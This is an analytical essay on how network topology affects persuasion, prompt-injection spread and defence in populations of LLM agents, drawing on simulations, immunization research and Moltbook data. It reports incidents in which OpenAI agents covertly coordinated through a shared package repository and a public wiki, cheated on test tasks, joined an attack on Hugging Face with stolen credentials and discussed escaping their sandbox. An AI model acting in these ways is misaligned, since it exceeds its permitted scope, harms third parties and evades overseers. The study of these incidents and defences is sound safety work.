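A team of six is too small to have many kinds of position. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents, and used 10,000 for their tests of harmful agents. They used the naming game to study conventions, which have no right answer. In this game, two agents meet, each says one of two words, and the meeting succeeds if the words match. Agents remember their last five meetings. They usually reach agreement across the population, although nobody tells them to.

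Querying a language model for every word would cost too much at this scale. An agent that remembers at most five meetings can be in only 1,365 states, so the researchers instead used tables from an earlier study that gave the probability of a model saying each word in each state. The tables covered four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and 11 word pairs, such as "husband" and "wife" or "tall" and "short".

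In the tipping tests, the ordinary agents started with memories full of agreement on one word. The rest, called committed agents, always said the other word. The researchers looked for the critical share, which is the smallest share of committed agents that made the population switch in at least half of 200 runs. They tried two networks in which some agents had more contacts than others. In the more unequal one, agents had between 4 and 100 contacts, with an average of 8.6.

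| Where the committed agents are | Median critical share, most unequal network | Median critical share, nearly equal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the unequal network, 260 committed agents at the hubs could therefore have the same effect as 1,600 at random positions or 3,490 at the least connected ones. The attacker only has to place committed agents where they have many contacts, and doesn't have to compromise anyone or send anything that looks malicious.

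Hubs seem to matter so much here mainly because they take part in more meetings. The simulation picks a random link for each meeting, so an agent with 50 contacts has ten times as many meetings as one with five. The best-connected 2.5% of agents average 55 contacts, compared with 8.6 for all agents, so they fill about 0.025 × 55/8.6 = 16% of the places on other agents' contact lists. A random 16% of agents fill about the same share, and the 35% with the fewest contacts, almost all of which have four, fill about 17%.

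In all three cases, the convention collapses when roughly one in six of an ordinary agent's contacts is committed. The same calculation gives about 13% for all three placements in the more equal network. These are rough estimates based on medians, but one of the study's controls supports them. Passaro and colleagues had the agents form conventions again while reshuffling all the links before every meeting, so that each agent kept the same number of contacts but its neighbors kept changing. The hubs' small lead in reaching a high level of agreement hardly changed, so it came from having more meetings rather than from who their neighbors were.

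In every condition, the hubs were the best placement or tied for best. But the model and the choice of words could matter far more than the position. With QwQ, committed agents were almost useless in one direction for three of the word pairs, and even at the hubs of the unequal network they had to make up 97.7% of the population. In the opposite direction, 7% at the hubs was enough for "husband" and "wife". With Llama, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn several conventions, and two others collapsed without any.

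### Why a test without a network can mislead

Earlier tests of tipping points in AI populations let any agent meet any other, a setup called well-mixed. These tests can overstate robustness. All positions in a well-mixed population are equivalent, so the tests can't measure how few committed agents an attacker would need at the hubs of a network. Committed agents are also often more effective in a network than in a well-mixed population, even when they are placed at random.

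The table gives the median critical shares for random positions. The "strong" convention is the word the well-mixed population prefers when it starts from scratch, and the "weak" one is the other word.

| Model | Convention to overturn | Well-mixed | Unequal network | Four contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 16.6% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 10.2% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 28.8% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
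| Phi-4 | Weak | 26.2% | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ | Strong | 43.5% | 37.1% | 42.2% |
| QwQ | Weak | 23.0% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama | Strong | 23.7% | 25.6% | 30.7% |
| Llama | Weak | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Based on tests in a well-mixed population of Phi-4 agents, an attacker would need more than a quarter of them. If each agent had only four contacts, half that number would be enough.

Chance clusters of committed agents are a likely reason. If 13% of agents are committed and everyone has four fixed contacts, about 8% of agents have at least two committed contacts. These agents hear the new word in at least half of their meetings, compared with 13% for everyone in a well-mixed population, so they may switch early and help convert their neighbors. This would be the local reinforcement that complex contagion relies on, but Passaro and colleagues did not test that explanation.

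The expected order held in five of the eight combinations of model and convention. Llama's strong conventions were instead harder to overturn in networks, so a well-mixed test would have understated their robustness. QwQ's strong conventions showed no consistent trend, and topology made no significant difference to Llama's weak ones.

A test in a well-mixed population, where any agent can interact with any other, can even predict the wrong convention for agents with only a few contacts. In runs with 100,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he", the agents always settled on "she" when the population was well mixed and always on "he" when each agent had four contacts.

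Real hubs might also behave differently from simulated ones. Passaro and colleagues' agents follow the same table regardless of how many contacts they have, but in Baumann and Starnini's experiment, agents that knew they had many contacts were swayed by a smaller fraction of them. If real hubs are also easier to convert, a convention could be less stable than these figures suggest.

### When agents choose their own contacts

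In both of these studies, the researchers decided which agents could talk to each other. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let networks of about 100 agents form while the agents worked on questions. A program proposed pairs of agents, and the receiving agent decided how much text, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning effort to give the other. The program favored types of agent that were already prominent, so the design contributed to the inequality.

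The researchers then fixed the network and tracked errors through five more rounds of messages on 50 questions. Errors that started with central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while errors from agents at the edge often stayed contained. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. Its chart shows only that errors became rarer in networks where the prominent agents were reliable and more common where they were unreliable.

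Agents assigned to explain an answer gained more influence than those assigned to check it, even when the checkers ran on a stronger model, so agents don't necessarily become central because they are right. A harmful agent might therefore gain a central position just by taking on an influential role, such as explaining answers.

Central agents can also spread correct information. In an earlier study by the same group, *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025), some of 100 agents received documents containing the right answer. Giving the documents to influential agents led more of the network to the right answer, but giving them to less influential agents made little difference. The influential agents were those near the start of a chain, near the root of a tree or, in a network with hubs, those with many connections. The advantage of a central position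 therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the content is harmful.

### An attack with a particular target

An attacker may not care how many agents it influences if only one of them has the permissions it wants. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that start at an agent reading outside material and succeed only if a privileged agent carries out an instruction. They used three software frameworks for agent teams, three language models and five topologies. The average success rate was 64% in stars, 61% in trees, 57% in rings, 54% in chains and 51% in meshes, where agents have many links to one another.

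The star was again the most vulnerable, but the differences were smaller than in the tests of persuasion. The choice of model mattered at least as much, with averages ranging from 50% for GPT-4o to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The mesh was the safest topology here, whereas the chain was safest on factual questions in *NetSafe*. When an attack has a target, the route from the entry point to that target may matter more than the attacker's average distance to the other agents. We can't tell from these averages, because the route changed along with the topology.

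### The missing test: a bridge with few contacts

None of these studies isolates the effect of an agent that has few contacts but joins two communities, like X in the nine-agent network. In a star, the hub has the most contacts and also controls every route. Passaro and colleagues varied only the number of contacts, but they linked agents at random, so there were no communities to connect. The go-between in the coding team was closer to a bridge, but it wasn't harmful at the start and had direct contact with every other agent.

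On Passaro and colleagues' evidence alone, X would be a poor place for a harmful agent because it has only two contacts. Abedini and colleagues' results suggest that it might be a better one, because everything that passes between the groups goes through X. But the outer agents in a star hear only from the hub, while A1 and B1 each hear from three teammates as well as X.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model can give a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5 as before, agents divide their attention equally among their contacts, and one agent is certain of a wrong answer that nobody else believes at first. The table shows the average belief in that answer once opinions have settled.

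| Place of the harmful agent | Other A agents | B agents | All eight other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| A1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| A2 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

X has the least influence overall. Even A2, which connects no other agents to each other, has more influence because it has three close teammates who also reinforce one another. But X has almost three times as much influence on the B agents as A1 does, and nine times as much as A2 does.

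These figures come from a model with invented values. To test them, researchers could build two communities of real agents, place the same stubborn agent in turn at a bridge, at a hub inside one community and at an ordinary position, and record the results for each community separately. If they reported only the average over all agents, X would rank last, even though no agent in group A could influence group B as much.

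## Is it better to guard the bridges or the hubs?

If a company can run strict checks on only a few of its agents, it could check the hubs or the bridges. Network scientists have mostly compared these strategies by deleting nodes from a network and measuring how much of it stays connected, or how far a simulated disease spreads through what remains. A deleted node represents an agent so well guarded that it can neither catch harmful behavior nor pass it on.

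Suppose the company can guard one agent in the nine-agent network, and a copied instruction spreads at every contact. Guarding X limits the instruction to four agents, wherever it starts. Guarding A1 limits it to three if it starts among A1's teammates and five if it starts elsewhere, an average of 4.25. Guarding A2 still lets it reach all eight others. A1 is almost as good as X because it is both a hub and part of the only route between the groups. The choice between hubs and bridges is harder when the best-connected agents are far from that route.

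### The case for hubs

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, most nodes had a similar number of links. The second was scale-free, meaning most nodes had very few links and a handful had very many. Deleting a random 5% of the scale-free network's nodes left the average distance between the others unchanged, but deleting the best-connected 5% doubled it. Deleting the best-connected 18% or so broke the scale-free network into small, disconnected groups. In the first network, deleting the best-connected nodes had about the same effect as deleting random ones.

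In a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing about 3% of the nodes, starting with the best connected, broke the network apart. Albert and colleagues considered this a weakness, but it helps someone trying to stop an infection, because immunizing a few hubs would protect almost the whole network.

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) applied the same test to Moltbook. Deleting the 10% of agents that commented on the most other agents shrank the largest connected group to about 45% of its original size. Deleting the 20% that received the most comments shrank it only to about 49%. A defender looking for hubs should therefore probably count outgoing connections.

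But the artificial networks in the 2000 study had no communities, so they could not show whether guarding bridges would have worked better.

### The case for bridges

Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, built networks that did have communities. Each network had 2,000 people in 50 communities of 40. At first, everyone had eight contacts inside their community, and another 2,000 links connected random pairs of people in different communities. The researchers then gradually replaced links between communities with links within them, which separated the communities further while keeping the average number of contacts at ten.

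They measured this separation by modularity, which compares the share of links inside communities with the share expected by chance:

*Q* = Σ ( *e*(*i*) − *a*(*i*)² ).

The sum runs over the communities. *e*(*i*) is the share of all links that lie inside community *i*, and *a*(*i*) is the share of all link ends that belong to its members. *Q* is 0 if links form without regard to community, and with *K* communities of equal size it can't exceed 1 − 1/*K*. The nine-agent network has a *Q* of only 0.43 (if X counts as part of the A group), even though a single route connects its two groups, because the maximum for two equal groups is 0.5. Modularity is therefore a poor way to compare a company that has two teams with one that has fifty. In Salathé and Jones's networks, *Q* ranged from about 0.76 to above 0.9.

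The simulated disease resembled flu. Each day, a person with *i* infected contacts caught it with probability 1 − e^(−β*i*), usually about 6% for one infected contact. People stayed infectious for five days on average and were immune afterwards. Before each outbreak, the researchers immunized a fixed share of the population, choosing people by degree, by betweenness or by random-walk centrality, which counts how often a random walk between two other people passes through someone. They ran 2,000 outbreaks for each combination of network, method and share immunized.

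When communities were well separated and few people were immunized, choosing whom to immunize by betweenness led to smaller outbreaks than choosing by degree. Random-walk centrality did best overall, probably because a disease doesn't always take the shortest path.

Degree became a worse guide partly because of how the researchers built the networks. Everyone started with exactly eight contacts inside their community, so anyone with a high degree had many contacts outside it, and degree was almost a count of bridging ties. As the researchers moved links from between communities to inside them, degree depended more on internal contacts and its correlation with betweenness fell.

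This also means that the artificial networks had no hubs like those in a scale-free network, so they were not a fair test of hub targeting. Salathé and Jones ran a better test with data from five American universities. They took students' Facebook friendships and kept only those between students who lived in the same dormitory or studied the same subject in the same year. The resulting networks had between 620 and 13,081 students. Choosing whom to immunize by random-walk centrality again worked better than choosing by degree, especially when few students were immunized.

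### Finding bridges without a map

Both kinds of centrality require a complete map, which health authorities never have. Salathé and Jones therefore devised a method they call the community bridge finder:

1. Start with a random person and move to a random contact, then to a contact of that contact, and so on, without returning to anyone.
2. From the third person onward, check whether the current person knows anyone visited earlier, apart from the one immediately before. If so, the walk is probably still inside one community, so keep going.
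3. If not, the previous person may be a bridge. As a further check, pick two other contacts of the current person and see whether either knows anyone visited earlier.
4. If neither does, immunize the previous person and start again somewhere else. If either does, continue the walk.

In the nine-agent network, a walk from A2 to A1 to X would select A1, because X is connected to A1 but not A2, and X's only other contact, B1, is connected to neither. A walk from A1 to X to B1 would select X. Guarding either A1 or X closes the route. To avoid endless searches, the method also immunizes any agent the walks have visited twice, so it selects some hubs too.

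The researchers compared the bridge finder with a simpler method that immunizes a random contact of a random person. The simpler method tends to find hubs, because people with many contacts appear on many contact lists. The bridge finder usually did better, but it did slightly worse when communities were almost completely separate. Outbreaks then rarely left the community where they began, so immunizing bridges prevented almost no infections, while immunizing well-connected members slowed the spread inside the community.

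Gong, Tang and colleagues (2013), in *An Efficient Immunization Strategy for Community Networks*, improved on the bridge finder by searching for "bridge hubs", people with many ties to other communities. Their method usually led to smaller outbreaks, including in networks from the same five universities. It did worse when modularity was around 0.95 or higher, and in two of the university networks when few people were immunized. A bridge with many outside ties is generally a better target than a bridge with one, so the number of ties still matters when choosing among bridges, as it does with hubs.

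### When the advice changes

Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2012), in *Global efficiency of local immunization on complex networks*, tested the strategies on 17 real networks, including email exchanges and a power grid. They compared degree and betweenness with a count of how many communities a node belongs to. (A1, X and B1 would all score 2.) They used two disease models and two levels of infectiousness, which made 68 scenarios. In 62 of them, either degree or the community count did at least as well as betweenness, although both need far less information.

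Hubs were usually the better targets when the disease could barely sustain itself. Such a disease crosses few of the available links, so the best defense is to remove as many links as possible. When the disease spread easily and communities were dense, nodes belonging to many communities were better targets, because a hub inside one community is linked mostly to neighbors that would catch the disease anyway. In Microsoft's wallet experiment, every agent in the test group passed the message on, which is closer to the case where the disease spreads easily.

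A defender also has to consider whether agents can be reinfected. The power grid consisted of small modules in a chain. Betweenness targeting separated the modules, which worked best against a new disease that left nodes immune. It worked less well against an established disease that nodes could catch repeatedly, because the disease kept circulating inside each module. Guarding bridges can therefore keep an attack from reaching the next team, but it does little about poisoned files that every team already has.

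In *Empirical determination of the optimum attack for fragmentation of modular networks*, de Abreu, Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves (2018) tried every possible way of deleting five nodes from each of 157 networks of 100 nodes, about 75 million combinations per network. Below a modularity (a measure of how separate the communities are) of about 0.7, the standard ways of choosing targets did little better than random choice. Above 0.7, repeatedly deleting the node with the highest betweenness came increasingly close to the best possible result. However, no node had more than six links, so these networks had no real hubs either. A company with two or three teams can't reach 0.7, however separate the teams are, so it shouldn't use that figure as a cutoff.

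Guarding bridges can work on some large networks but not on others. In *Measuring Node Contribution to Community Structure with Modularity Vitality*, Magelinski, Bartulovic and Carley (2020) scored each node by how much modularity falls when it is deleted. Nodes that hold a community together get positive scores, and bridges get negative ones. In the nine-agent network, A1 scores +0.07 and X scores −0.07. Deleting the 1.6% of nodes with the lowest scores from Pennsylvania's road network left no connected piece larger than 1% of the original. But on a Twitter network from the 2019 Canadian election, every community-based method tested failed to break up the network because there were too many other routes. Magelinski and colleagues conclude that acting against individual users is unlikely to stop misinformation on such a platform.

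### What does a false alarm at a bridge cost?

These studies assume that immunizing a node does no harm, but a guard that wrongly blocks a bridge also stops useful work from passing between groups. Itkin (2026), in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, simulated this problem with 240 simple learning agents rather than language models. Each agent keeps a table of how well three actions (loyal, moderate and radical) have worked for it, and usually picks the one that has worked best.

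The agents belong to six communities. Two agents have an 8% chance of being linked if they are in the same community and a 0.4% chance if they are in different ones. The 12% of agents with the highest betweenness, about 28, count as bridges. Each agent's content is harmless (35% of agents), productive (45%) or dangerous (20%). A regulator sees only a classifier's guess about the content and can punish bridges more often when the classifier labels them dangerous.

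Itkin scores the regulator by a "governance loss":

loss = *M* × *D* + *F* × *P* + *u*².

*M* is the share of bridges that are dangerous but that the classifier misses, and *D* is the share of bridges that are dangerous and choose the radical action. *F* is the share of bridges the classifier wrongly labels dangerous, and *P* is the share of all agents the regulator punishes. The last term, the square of the average probability of punishment, stands for the cost of enforcement. Usefulness is the agents' average payoff.

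| Classifier | Usefulness | Bridges wrongly labeled dangerous | Bridges dangerous but missed | Governance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.213 | 0% | 0% | 0.039 |
| Moderate errors | 2.212 | 7.7% | 5.0% | 0.056 |
| Many false alarms | 2.216 | 22.8% | 5.1% | 0.088 |
| Many missed dangers | 2.211 | 5.3% | 15.2% | 0.057 |

Usefulness hardly changes, but frequent false alarms more than double the loss, from 0.039 to 0.088. The second term accounts for nearly all of the increase. The regulator punishes about 20% of agents, so that term is roughly 0.228 × 0.20 = 0.046.

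The simulation is weak evidence for Itkin's conclusion that measures of overall performance can hide damage at bridges, although a company that judged a filter only by its agents' total output could miss such damage. The classifier makes errors at the same rate everywhere, so about 23% of all agents, not just of bridges, get a false alarm. In the published formula for punishment, the label changes an agent's risk only if the agent is a bridge, so classifier errors have few ways to affect total usefulness. Punishment also doesn't cut any links, so the simulation never shows two communities failing to cooperate. The loss rises because the false-alarm rate is part of its definition, and Itkin acknowledges that detecting what the measure was designed to detect is only a proof of concept. An ordinary count of false alarms across all agents would also have revealed the problem.

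The underlying worry is still reasonable. In the setting with many false alarms, the classifier labels 35% of productive content dangerous. A filter with that error rate at X would block 35% of the useful messages between the A and B agents, and those messages have no other route. Filters at A1, X and B1 would let through only 27% (0.65³) if their mistakes were independent. By contrast, a filter at A1 would not affect messages that A2 sends directly to A3. So if a crossing has only one route, a second filter should have to catch enough additional attacks to justify the useful messages it blocks.

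Itkin also let the regulator learn how much harder to punish suspicious bridges. It settled on about 1.5 times the normal rate whether or not false alarms were common, because its reward included no penalty for acting on them. A security team judged only by the attacks it stops might make the same mistake.

### Does danger spread further from a bridge?

Itkin also tested the assumption that errors at bridges are more dangerous. In one experiment, the dangerous 20% of agents were mostly bridges, and in another they were mostly not. The classifier missed most of the dangerous agents in both. An average of 21.8% of agents ended up choosing the radical action in each experiment, over 50 runs. Ten times as many links between communities made no difference. These results are not surprising, because betweenness describes paths of several hops, and influence in this version of the simulation traveled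 only one hop, from an agent to its immediate contacts.

In the next experiment, dangerous content could spread from agent to agent. An agent could adopt it once a certain share of the agents linked to it had done so. The table shows the largest share of agents that had the content at any one time when that threshold was 35%.

| Where the dangerous agents started | Peak share with dangerous content |
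|---|---|
| Bridges | 56.1% |
| Well-connected agents that weren't bridges | 55.5% |
| Random agents that weren't bridges | 36.5% |

Position now mattered a great deal, but bridges had no advantage over other well-connected agents. Degree and betweenness were correlated at 0.96, and bridges had 1.7 times as many connections as other agents. When a single contact was enough for adoption, the starting position mattered little because the content spread widely from anywhere.

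This experiment was not a good test of bridges, so its results are only weak evidence against Salathé and Jones. To let the content cross between communities, Itkin raised the chance of a link between agents in different communities from 0.4% to 3%. If each community has 40 agents, an agent links to about three agents inside its community and six outside. That gives a modularity of about 0.18, well below that of the networks in which targeting bridges worked. The dangerous content also started with 48 agents, so almost every community would have had some. The experiment therefore shows which agents are best at spreading content that is already in most communities. Salathé and Jones started each outbreak with one person, so the disease had to cross between communities to cause a large outbreak.

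### How often does a bridge have few connections?

If every bridge is also a hub, both strategies select the same agents, so the choice matters only in networks that have bridges with few connections. *Correlations among centrality measures in complex networks* found a strong correlation between degree and betweenness in several kinds of network. But *Statistical Characteristics and Community analysis of Urban Road Networks* (2019) found only a weak one in nine road networks. A road junction rarely joins more than a few roads, even if it leads to the only bridge over a river. The 2019 paper also notes that the worldwide airport network is another exception to the usual pattern.

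In the nine-agent network, the correlation between degree and betweenness is 0.24. Even when the correlation is high, there can be a few exceptions, such as a go-between that connects one small team to everyone else. Itkin similarly says that the two measures could diverge in networks where a node with few links is the only connection between two parts.

In agent systems, a bridge can be a hub or an agent or file with few connections. In a star network, the hub is also the bridge. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes an attack on such a system that began with an outer agent. The defense misidentified the compromised agent but cut the hub's outgoing channels, and the attack spread no further. Bridges with few connections are more likely where separate teams share a single file or go-between, such as the invented company's project file, which a list of the busiest agents would omit.

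For conventions and beliefs, hubs are probably the safer choice, since Passaro and colleagues found that committed agents could overturn a convention most easily from hubs. For copied instructions that take hold after one exposure, a company with well-separated teams should look for bridges first. It may be able to guard both, because a bridge with few connections often carries little traffic, so checking it may add little work.

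## Where have bridges appeared in real agent populations?

Researchers have mostly compared bridges with hubs in networks that were artificial, human or very small. In 2026, they could map large populations of real agents from the records those agents left. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, a few accounts were active in many forums while most kept to one. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone found places to leave text for one another, and this shared storage was the bridge between them.

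### Accounts that span many forums

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected public data from Moltbook's first 12 days, January 28 to February 8, 2026. The data cover 15,083 accounts, 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments in 759 forums. About 63% of the accounts that commented did so in only one forum. One account commented in 250 of the 759 forums.

The forums were already connected, even though an account like that looks like a bridge between them. Price and colleagues linked two accounts if both had posted in the same forum. A forum with *k* posters creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 such links, and the resulting network had about 32 million links among 10,191 accounts. The main reason was one general forum, which would need only about 8,000 posters to produce that many links by itself. When the researchers left out every forum with more than 100 posters, 804 accounts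 remained in 99 communities, with a modularity of 0.90. The large forums evidently did more to connect the platform than any single account could.

Some accounts still stood out. Price and colleagues gave a shared forum less weight the more posters it had, dropped the weakest links, and then ranked the accounts by number of links and by betweenness. The tenth most-connected account had 98% as many links as the first. Betweenness was far more uneven, with the second-ranked account scoring about half as high as the first and the third less than a fifth as high. Neither of the top two accounts by betweenness was among the ten best-connected, so a defender who guarded only those ten would have missed both. The two top-ten lists shared only four accounts.

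These links show that two accounts posted in the same place, but not that either read the other's posts. Comments are closer to contact, so the researchers also built a network with an arrow from each commenter to the author of the post. About 70% of the links in that network ran between different communities, so contact between communities didn't depend on a handful of accounts. This is only mild evidence against the bridge hypothesis on Moltbook, because the researchers had set their algorithm to find many small communities, and dividing a network into smaller communities makes more of its links run between them.

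### Removing the busiest commenters

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* covers a larger set of Moltbook data, with 39,924 accounts and about 1.5 million comments. Its network also has arrows from commenters to authors. The table shows how much of the largest connected group, ignoring arrow direction, was left after the researchers deleted some accounts.

| Accounts deleted | Chosen at random | Those that received comments from the most accounts | Those that commented on the most accounts |
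|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Randomly deleting 20% of accounts cut off almost none of the others. Deleting the 1% that commented on the most other accounts, about 400, cut off another 24%, or more than 9,000. Many of these had probably received comments only from the deleted accounts. If so, the deletions mostly isolated single accounts rather than separating communities.

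The researchers did not choose accounts by betweenness, so their experiment tests hubs rather than bridges. It also overstates the effect of deletion, because an account that loses its link to a prolific commenter can still open the general forum and read what everyone else has written there.

Connectivity also depends heavily on the direction of the links. Nearly all the accounts (99.9%) belonged to one connected group if links could be followed either way, but only 33.5% belonged to the largest group in which every account could reach every other by following the links in their actual direction.

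### What a comment shows about influence

In both studies, the arrows point from the commenter to the post's author, but influence may run from the author to the commenter. An agent that writes a relevant comment has presumably read the post, while the public data don't show whether the author read the comment. A map of exposure should therefore probably reverse the arrows. The account that commented in 250 forums would then be one of the most exposed on the platform. It would endanger other agents only if they read its comments.

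There is little sign that they responded. Only about 1% of the arrows in Price and colleagues' network had a matching arrow in the opposite direction. The true figure may be higher, because Moltbook's public interface returned at most 100 comments per post and left out replies to comments. The missing comments are mostly from the busiest discussions, where the most central accounts were also active.

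An account that comments often may not read much. In the larger dataset, one account wrote 120,969 comments, about 8% of the total. A simple script that posts the same comment everywhere would look like a major hub in this network, even though it reads nothing and other agents might learn to ignore it.

The public data also can't separate an agent's own choices from its owner's instructions, according to Price and colleagues. Only agents were meant to post on Moltbook, but they cite a Reuters report that the platform did little or nothing to verify this. Some of the content was formulaic. In the ten largest topics, 836 of 2,659 posts were commands to create crypto tokens or messages to verify an identity, and one title appeared 413 times across the platform. Among the 100 best-connected accounts, 14 promoted the same cryptocurrency and formed a group in which nearly everyone was linked. One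 owner running 14 accounts would produce that pattern without any agent influencing another.

Most accounts were also active too briefly to serve as lasting bridges. Half were active for less than two and a half minutes. Their posts remained in the forums, where agents that arrived days later could read them.

### A package repository that joined 1,200 agents

The clearest case of a store acting as a bridge comes from the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI gave the three researchers, who work at the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Unlike the Moltbook data, the transcripts record what agents read as well as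 what they wrote.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own isolated environment and no channel to any other. But they all got their software packages from the same internal repository, which wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from the others. Late on July 8, an agent whose task was impossible left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

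In graph theory terms, the repository was close to being an articulation point. Without it, nearly all of these agents would have been cut off from one another. Some had other ways to communicate, such as sharing files on outside services, but Wijk and colleagues think these carried a small minority of the relevant traffic. OpenAI estimates that the main board accounted for at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication inside the repository. A second board in another part of the repository had started about five hours earlier but never became as popular.

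A defender who knew that agents were leaving one another messages in this repository on June 26 could have named it as the most likely bridge in July. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on July 6, which erased those messages, but the agents it launched from July 7 had started a new board by the following afternoon. This is good evidence that a defender can identify a bridge before an attack, although in this case only because the repository had been one before.

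### What spread across the board

Agents used a shared board to post questions, findings, software and requests for help, but misconduct also spread through it. On July 10, one agent posted login credentials for Hugging Face that it had found on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and posted it. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had joined efforts against Hugging Face. That share then rose to more than 90%, and about 700 agents took part in all.

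The figures of 700 out of 1,200 and "over 90%" describe different groups. The 1,200 include every agent that used the board up to July 13, and many of them were probably not running when the attack took off. The 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of those may have joined only briefly. The 1,200 were also a small part of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. Those that found the board usually had impossible tasks and had been searching for a way to cheat, so the 90% isn't the chance that an ordinary agent would join.

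Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label why each one joined. An agent could have several reasons. The model labeled 97 as hoping to learn how the test would be scored, 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 as mentioning helping other agents. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack suited a goal they already had, and few needed to be told to join.

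Seeing other agents take part may have helped draw agents into the attack. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another read what was going on, judged it malicious and stayed out. Each newcomer to the board saw both a working method and a crowd of agents already using it, so we can't tell from this incident whether one example would have been enough or whether agents needed reinforcement from several. There is also no comparison group, because the investigation covered only agents that had used the board. Still, an isolated agent would have had to find the credentials and the method by itself.

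The spread of harmless conventions is easier to trace. On July 9, an agent created and announced a mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave messages for it alone, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent set up a mailbox, apparently without having seen the first, and this one received messages. From the dates alone, it would have looked like a copy of the first. Some hours after that, another agent looked at a newly created mailbox and made its own seven minutes after the new one appeared. This was the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found.

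Conventions also reached agents that came later. On July 13, some agents began signing their messages to prove who had written them, and by the end of the day 19 agents had published keys for checking signatures. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice from what the earlier ones had left there. A shared store can therefore connect two groups of agents even if they never run at the same time.

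### How much did the coordinators matter?

Some agents on the board assigned work to others. The most prominent of these coordinators in the first days arrived about ten hours after the first message. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of findings and handed over its projects. While this coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11.

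The coordinator's work reached more agents than those it assigned directly, because agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator, directly or through others. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The coordinator was a hub, but it had no private channel to the agents it directed. It sent its assignments through the same board that all the agents used for messages.

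It played only a minor part in leading the attack on Hugging Face. A language model used in the investigation picked out eleven agents as the attack's most important coordinators, and all eleven had stopped running by early on July 12. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

This may show the effect of removing hubs, but other explanations are at least as good. A large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, around 01:30 UTC, and fewer agents send fewer messages whether or not the missing ones were coordinators. Nobody has established why they stopped, though Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process ended their runs. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue because the attack had turned up little that helped with their tests, and on July 13 Hugging Face locked them out.

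The board itself kept working. On July 13 agents went back to working on the repository, and a different agent became an important coordinator. This suggests the agents could replace a coordinator more easily than they could have replaced the store. A proper test would stop only the coordinators in some runs and the same number of ordinary agents in others, then compare how much activity continued.

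All of these details warrant caution because OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could remove information from what they published. The investigators also had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, some of which ran to millions of tokens. The basic account of who wrote to the board is more reliable, because the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them.

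### A German wiki and other websites

Another group of OpenAI agents had already built a bridge on the open web. DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In September 2026, a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had been using it as a message board, and OpenAI confirmed the incident.

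Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarizes the group's timeline. The agents were working on timed tasks and left answers and tips for one another. They made test edits on a wiki page on May 11 and began posting collections of links on DseWiki on May 24, which a moderator cleaned up on June 2. Activity rose sharply from June 16, with about 13,000 edits in a week, then dropped to zero on June 22. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. A last burst of edits, on a different topic, followed on July 1 and 2.

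Published counts of agent activity on the wiki differ. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits by agents over roughly two months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages over six weeks.

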